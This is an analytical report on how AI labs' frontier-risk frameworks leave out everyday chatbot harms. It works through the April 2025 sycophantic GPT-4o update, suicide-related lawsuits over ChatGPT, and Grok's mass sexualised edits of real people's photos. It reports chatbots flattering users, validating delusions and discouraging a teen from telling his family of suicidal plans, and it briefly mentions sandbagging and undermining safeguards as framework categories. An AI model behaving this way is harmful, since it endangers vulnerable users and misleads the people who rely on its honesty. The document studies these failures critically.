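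Version 2 still appears to be in force, though OpenAI plans to change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra as Critical for hacking, and linked to the April 2025 version. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no replacement. The changes OpenAI described in August would bring together monitoring, alignment and security, but OpenAI did not mention adding everyday harms.

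In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Of all the categories OpenAI has tracked, persuasion was the closest to everyday harm, because a persuasive chatbot can change people's beliefs in an ordinary conversation.

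OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2 because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. It also said the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion partly through the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. It also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it continues to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

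Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that other teams at OpenAI could handle moderate levels of persuasion. But he did not think society could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. He argued that a preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they become problems, so the weakness of current models was no reason to stop tracking persuasion.

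OpenAI's treatment of the other categories supports him. When it published version 2, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, but it tracked those areas because later models might. By the same standard, it should have judged persuasion by the danger at the Critical level, which could easily be severe. OpenAI could still have argued that the threat was too poorly understood to measure, but it had created the Research Categories for such threats. It moved nuclear weapons there, even though it cannot fully study them without classified information.

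OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation in May 2026 as one of four risk categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess this risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no capability tiers for manipulation, although it has three each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which may only become visible when many accounts spread the same message, but less so for a model's effect on a single user, which a lab can study before release.

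The new category would not cover most everyday harm in any case. OpenAI's examples are coordinated campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, and a chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely user to stop seeing friends is not part of one.

### A worked example: chatbots and suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these rates to 1.2 million, 1.2 million, and 560,000 people, respectively. The groups overlap, so adding these figures would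 count some people more than once.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. Suppose that 800,000 users a week show signs of suicidal planning and the detection system finds all of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users, it adds about 400,000 people, and a third of the 1.2 million total would be mistakes. The system could also miss people, which would lower the estimate.

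The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. Platformer cites an estimate by the National Alliance on Mental Illness that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

Newer figures mostly concern the number of users. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million a week but gave no new rate of suicidal planning. If the rate had stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people. In December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cited a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1.8 million people at the same rate. It noted that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

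What matters for the framework is how much harm the chatbot adds. As an illustration only, suppose that using it raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for people in a group that stays at 1.2 million:

1,200,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200 additional deaths a year.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, not an estimate. At 1 in 10,000, there would be 120 additional deaths. The chatbot might lower the total if it persuades more people to seek help than it harms. But the calculation shows that a risk too small for any one family or doctor to notice could kill more than a thousand people a year.

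The verdict on OpenAI's criteria depends on whether we consider one user or all of them:

| Criterion | One user's death | Deaths across all users |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Met, if the added risk is real |
| Measurable | Unclear | Unclear |
| Severe | Failed | Unclear |
| Net new | Failed | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met | Probably failed |

Plausibility is the easiest to establish. Platformer reports that people have talked chatbots into giving them instructions for suicide, and that some have used a chatbot's advice to end their lives. Thousands of deaths would require the same thing to happen in many separate conversations, but would not require a new mechanism.

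Severity is harder to judge because OpenAI sets no time limit for counting harm. In the illustration, the chatbot causes 1,200 deaths in one year and 2,400 in two. An attack or an epidemic is usually counted as one event, but for a popular product someone has to choose when to start and stop counting. OpenAI's definition also includes grave injuries, so people who survive a suicide attempt with lasting damage would count too.

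Whether the harm is net new depends on how we describe it, and OpenAI could defend either answer. In 2021 a suicidal person could already go online and find methods and other people's encouragement. But OpenAI allows an outcome to count as new because of its scale or cost, and in 2021 nobody could offer hundreds of millions of people a private conversation at any hour.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the main obstacle to counting chatbot deaths. Each death is permanent, but a lab can prevent further deaths by changing the model. OpenAI estimated that its new safeguards and the October 2025 update had cut substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Nobody can modify a pathogen this way after its release. So although each chatbot death is irremediable and the total may be severe, the total is unlikely to be irremediable too. The same is true of any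 harm that reaches people one at a time and that a lab can reduce as it occurs, even if the total is very large.

OpenAI could reply that the framework should work this way, because preparing in advance matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. But a lab can only correct a harm it has noticed, and OpenAI published these estimates almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. The word "irremediable" also excludes any harm that a lab could fix, even if the lab never fixes it.

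### Capabilities and behaviour

OpenAI already has tests for these conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult ones about suicide and self-harm, its automatic graders judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The doubt about measurability arises because OpenAI's clinicians did not always agree about what a good answer was. When they rated the same replies, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement makes the tests less precise but still useful.

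However, the framework requires tests of capability, or what a model can do, whereas sycophancy is something a model tends to do. To measure capability, OpenAI uses a model's most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. To measure sycophancy, it needs to test the model as users encounter it, with its usual instructions and safeguards. A test of maximum ability can't measure how often a model will agree that a user's family is plotting against him. A more capable model might be better at spotting a delusion or at elaborating on it.

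Because the framework emphasizes capability, it requires OpenAI to examine a new or updated model only if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. A change that only makes a chatbot warmer or more agreeable would not qualify, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew later in April 2025 was largely such a change.

OpenAI's framework covers some behaviour as well as capabilities. It describes both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as matters of a model's "ability and propensity", and one argument it accepts for a model's safety is that the model reliably acts on human values. It includes these tendencies because they could lead to catastrophe or hide one. OpenAI could define a threshold for validating delusions in the same way. The distinction between capability and behaviour therefore explains why sycophancy does not fit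 the current framework, but it is not a good reason to leave sycophancy out of every framework.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large labs also reserve their frameworks for extreme harm. They differ most over manipulation.

| Lab | Main risks in its framework | Everyday harms outside it | Where the lab deals with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Sycophancy, emotional reliance, mishandled crises, harassment | Model Spec, usage policies, general safety tests |
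| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research | The same | Usage Policy, Claude's constitution |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | The same, including manipulation that causes less than severe harm | Prohibited-use policy, guidelines for the Gemini app |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The same, and manipulation of any kind | Terms of use, internal content rules for its chatbots |

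The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic risk. OpenAI later described catastrophic risk in similar terms. Anthropic covers everyday harms in two other documents. The Usage Policy forbids using its model, Claude, to harass people or promote self-harm. The constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, says Claude should not flatter people or encourage a dependence they would not endorse on reflection.

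Anthropic needs standards for its models as well as rules for users, because rules for users don't prevent sycophancy. A person whose chatbot agrees with their delusions has usually broken no rule. To protect that person, a lab has to set standards for how the model behaves and test whether the model meets them.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards including harm that arises through conversation. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan presented the third version of its framework and announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with the model, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind's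 decision shows that a lab can at least define a threshold for persuasion, although terms such as "high-stakes" leave the lab a lot of discretion.

This threshold might apply to harm spread across many conversations, since Google DeepMind refers to the scale of the expected harm and not to a single incident. But the company treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone exploits the model to influence other people. Sycophancy can occur without such a person, because training on users' approval can produce it even if nobody at the company wants to mislead users. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app cover some of the harms the framework leaves out, including harassment and instructions for suicide.

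Meta's framework, which OpenAI drew on partly for its own criteria, starts from specific catastrophes and works backwards to the capabilities that would make them possible. Meta required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, but did not separately require it to be measurable. Chatbot harm to suicidal users would therefore not be excluded because capability tests might fail to measure it, but it could still be excluded because it can be remedied. Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say to children later caused a separate scandal.

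### What the high bar protects and what it leaves out

Setting a high bar for catastrophic harm, in separate rules with fixed thresholds, helps keep people working on rare disasters that have not yet happened. Everyday harms constantly produce complaints, news stories and lawsuits. By February 2026 there were enough mental-health cases over ChatGPT for a California court to coordinate them in a single proceeding. Nobody can sue over a pandemic that has not happened. If the same committee had to rank every safety problem by urgency, it would often put problems that had already injured users and drawn press attention first.

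A narrow scope also makes the rules easier to enforce. If a framework covered every harm a chatbot might cause, almost every model would violate some part of it, and executives would get used to granting exceptions. OpenAI can halt work when a model reaches the Critical level partly because models rarely do.

But users whose injuries fall below the bar have weaker protection. The Model Spec describes good behaviour in detail, and OpenAI revised it in October 2025 to say more clearly that a model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming beliefs that may be signs of illness. It does not set a failure rate at which a release must stop. No such limit bound Anthropic either, so it could release Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even though they had got worse in some conversations about suicide. If the same models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic's policy would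 have required it to meet a defined standard of protection.

The law can widen this difference. California and the EU both require large developers to document how they manage catastrophic or systemic risks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply. A lab that neglects those risks may face regulatory action for breaking its own published rules. Mental-health testing has no equivalent place in these documents, though a company can still be sued over mental-health harms.

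The rules for catastrophic risks are also weaker than they look. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of version 2 but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how certain it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, it concludes, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

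Leaving a harm out of a safety framework does not by itself take staff or money from those who work on it. OpenAI carried out its October 2025 mental-health update entirely outside the Preparedness Framework. In the lawsuit over the death of their son Adam, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI shortened safety testing and weakened protections against self-harm to keep users engaged. If they are right, commercial pressure rather than catastrophic-risk evaluation caused the harm. The frameworks are better evidence that teams working on different harms have unequal authority. A team that finds a Critical hacking capability can cite a rule requiring development to halt. A team that finds a rise in bad answers to suicidal users has no such rule to cite and must persuade someone to act.

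A lab could reduce that inequality without lowering its threshold for catastrophic harm by adopting separate thresholds for harm that accumulates. These could be based on the number of people affected over a year and the failure rate in realistic conversations. The Safety Advisory Group would not have to compare a suicide with a pandemic, because each would have its own threshold. The company would still tolerate only so much delay from the two sets of rules combined, and it would need much better estimates of how much harm its chatbot adds.

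## Why did OpenAI release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o?

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought a planned update to GPT-4o felt wrong, but they had no measurements to support that impression and no rule that would block the release. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The case is unusually well documented, because the company published two accounts of what went wrong and reporters later interviewed dozens of current and former OpenAI employees. We can therefore check whether work on catastrophic risks had left too little effort for preventing everyday harm.

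### From release to rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. In the year after its launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The company expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. It began the rollout on April 24 and finished the next day.

Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions someone who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying reply. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

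Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman had just written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG, or something close to it, remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5.

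When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, some of whom objected to losing the more agreeable model and complained that the newer one was cold.

### How user feedback taught the model to flatter

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals. Separate signals can measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users. The model learns from the combined score, so the weights OpenAI gives the signals strongly affect what it learns.

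For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a signal can lose influence without changing. A user asks whether to put her savings into a doubtful business. The primary signal scores a candid reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering reply 6, while user feedback scores the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9.

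| Weight on user feedback | Combined score, candid reply | Combined score, flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Candid |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Candid |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

Training starts to favour flattery once user feedback has more than a third of the weight, even though the candid reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

The example also suggests how OpenAI could have missed the problem. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. Two adjustments that each gave user feedback another 20% of the weight would look harmless on their own but produce flattery together. The real update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It found that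 memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows how someone feels about a single reply, but not whether a month of constant agreement has left them worse off.

OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and the company used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it did not get much better at science or reasoning, but users liked the finished model. Engineers therefore kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This account comes from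 the blogger ziyunli's excerpts of a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*.

### What the reviewers checked

OpenAI put the update through a series of checks before launch. Its own account gives the purpose of each check, and some of the results:

| Stage | What OpenAI checked | Result for the April update | Could it block a launch? |
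|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good | OpenAI does not describe these as blocking |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off | Only if managers chose to act on them |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes, though tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress |
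| Frontier-risk checks | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in potentially frontier models | No result reported | Yes |
| A/B tests | Reactions of a small number of users | Good | OpenAI does not describe these as blocking |

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model imitates its user, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process, so no stage of that process tested for sycophancy. Tests aimed at malicious users could block a release, but they could not catch sycophancy, because someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not asking for anything forbidden.

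OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. But it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good results were partly a sign that the training had worked, and poor evidence that it had been a good idea.

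Managers had to weigh these numbers against a few testers' impressions and went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour, even when the only evidence was indirect or subjective and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI had made the changes it promised.

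### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Readers can't judge the motives of anonymous sources, but several people confirmed each main detail about the April release.

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the replies from one of these versions, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

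The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, but that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack and reported something vaguer in the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it described in the post-mortem.

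The company also knew little about what was happening to people who already used ChatGPT. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, material showing child exploitation. It did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In March, Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it, about a month before the company released HH.

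Concern about emotional dependence went back much further. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some employees thought the arrangement with Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

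### The study of heavy users

OpenAI first studied how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional well-being after introducing a more humanlike voice in May 2024. Outside testers had started thanking the chatbot more often, and told it they would miss it when testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month.

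The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

This is a correlation, so it could mean that heavy use harms people, that people already struggling turn to the chatbot more, or both. The study examined use and attachment in general and did not test sycophancy. But it gave OpenAI a reason to be wary of treating more use as a sign of success, and the results came out in March 2025, before the company released HH.

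The researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, and that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company took up the idea months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Harms reported and harms alleged

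Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporting doesn't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours, and it encouraged his belief that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. He was paranoid for about three weeks before he broke free with help from Google's Gemini. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks repeatedly contacted OpenAI's support staff and described the psychological harm. Their replies were largely generic, and some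 offered advice on personalization settings.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he killed himself in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested calling a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. These conversations started before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have prompted them.

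His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) claims that ChatGPT was defective in design, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that the company is liable for wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would suggest that the company put protection against copyright claims ahead of users' safety, a choice unrelated to catastrophic risk.

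OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Outside court, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This supports part of the Raines' account of the product, but it does not establish what caused their son's death.

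In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with 11 other suits on February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. Another judge, Ethan Schulman, was overseeing 33 coordinated suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The Raines' claims about causation remain allegations.

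The same is true of other cases. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to proceed without waiting for a similar case in state court. The judge did not decide what part, if any, ChatGPT played in the deaths.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, partly over sycophancy, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase use and make people dependent. They also accuse it of breaking a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and they cite the conduct of its AI agents in the Hugging Face incident. They accuse OpenAI of rushing out models without enough testing for either everyday harms or catastrophic risks, but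 they do not suggest that work on one took resources from the other.

### Was the lack of a test to blame?

Sycophancy was a familiar problem when OpenAI released HH, and it was not very hard to measure, so the lack of a test is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the release. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to test data that Anthropic has made public. OpenAI was working on its own tests when it released HH, but had not finished them.

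A basic test for sycophancy is easy to run. A lab can ask a model the same question several times, state a different user opinion each time, and count how often the answer changes to match. This would miss some sycophancy, because there is no agreed answer to whether a start-up idea is brilliant, and single questions can't reveal flattery that builds up over weeks. But HH flattered people so openly that even a crude test of how it responded to bad ideas would probably have raised concern.

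Without a test, the Model Behavior team had only impressions to offer. It remains unclear why OpenAI still had no test in 2025. Even with one, the company might have used it only to track progress, as it mostly did with its tests for hallucination and deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's conversation, found a similar problem after release. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, which could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks. But this signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety system.

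### Did testing for catastrophe take the effort?

If catastrophic-risk evaluation had crowded out work on sycophancy, staff or testing time would have moved from model behaviour to weapons and hacking tests, or new resources would have gone to those tests instead. Neither OpenAI nor the employees in the Times investigation describe anything like this.

Georgetown Law describes cuts to several kinds of safety work. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. One of the team's leaders wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence reportedly left in the following months. Two weeks before the release of HH, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources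 it spent on safety testing. If long-term safety research and everyday testing were both losing resources, they more likely lost them to product work than to weapons testing.

These cuts don't completely rule out the possibility that catastrophic-risk testing crowded out work on everyday harms. Superalignment was a research team, separate from the people who tested for weapons risks, and those testers might have kept their budget while other teams lost theirs. We would need to see OpenAI's internal budgets to know.

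If OpenAI had done no weapons testing that spring, user feedback would still have had the same weight in training, users would have liked HH just as much in the A/B test, and the Model Behavior team would still have had no veto. The result would have changed only if OpenAI had used the freed-up staff to build a sycophancy test and managers had acted on the results.

There is better evidence that catastrophic-risk evaluation had more authority than everyday harm mitigation, since no written rule stopped managers from setting aside a tester's concern about flattery. But OpenAI also looked more carefully for fraud and child exploitation, which are not catastrophic risks, than for distress. The company mainly thought of safety as stopping people from misusing its products, so it gave less attention to harm to people who used them normally.

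### Did usage decide the matter?

If usage decided the release, managers would have chosen popularity over caution more than once, and the evidence fits this explanation best. OpenAI trained HH on users' approval, picked it partly because people came back to it, and overruled its experts because users in the test liked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking how often people used the product had been controversial within OpenAI in 2023. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

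The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

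However, Code Orange came six months after HH, so it doesn't show what managers were thinking in April. The accounts of the April decision mention a measure of usage but no numerical target. Managers may also have believed that people preferred HH because it was more useful, which is close to OpenAI's explanation. And OpenAI did not always put popularity first. It made GPT-5 less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend.

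In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Two months later, with Google catching up, he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he called for "better use of user signals". That could mean giving more weight to the kind of feedback that had caused the sycophancy in April, or interpreting it more carefully.

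## What do the Grok and Meta chatbot scandals show?

OpenAI does a great deal of catastrophic-risk testing, which may have left it too little effort for preventing sycophancy. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are not known for such testing, so it is a less plausible explanation for their failures. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots flirt with children. A few months later, xAI's chatbot, Grok, flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real people. If catastrophic-risk work were the main reason labs neglect everyday harms, labs that do little of it should have handled those harms better.

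### How people used Grok to undress strangers

Musk also owns X, where users can ask Grok for a picture in a public post and get the result in a public reply. On December 29, 2025, users got a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that their instructions included "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

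The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters of them asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some users posted these requests in reply to women's self-portraits, and some coached each other on how to word them.

Three groups tried to measure the scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) has the earliest results, from January 5. For The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), reporters used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample and used AI to help classify it.

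| Group | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million, in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million, in 11 days |

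The two totals are closer than they look, because the Times did not try to count images of men. Almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is near the Times' figure.

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 on X. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a generated picture.

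Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not check whether people had consented to the edits. The three million figure is not a count of victims, because some users edited pictures of themselves and some people appeared in many images. But all these counts leave out anything people made privately in the separate Grok app.

### Restrictions and investigations

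*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by January 3, Grok's account had posted that it had identified "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot itself posts from that account, so this may not have been a considered company statement. X's safety account warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

On January 9 the feature became available only to paying users. Fewer people could then misuse it, but someone who paid could still edit an image of a stranger to undress them. On January 14 the companies added technical limits on such edits, banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature where it was illegal.

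The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

Several countries banned Grok, France opened an investigation, and the EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

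Nine months later Ofcom had not reached a decision. On October 14 it said it was now considering whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had tightened its age checks on pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented.

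### What xAI's safety rules covered

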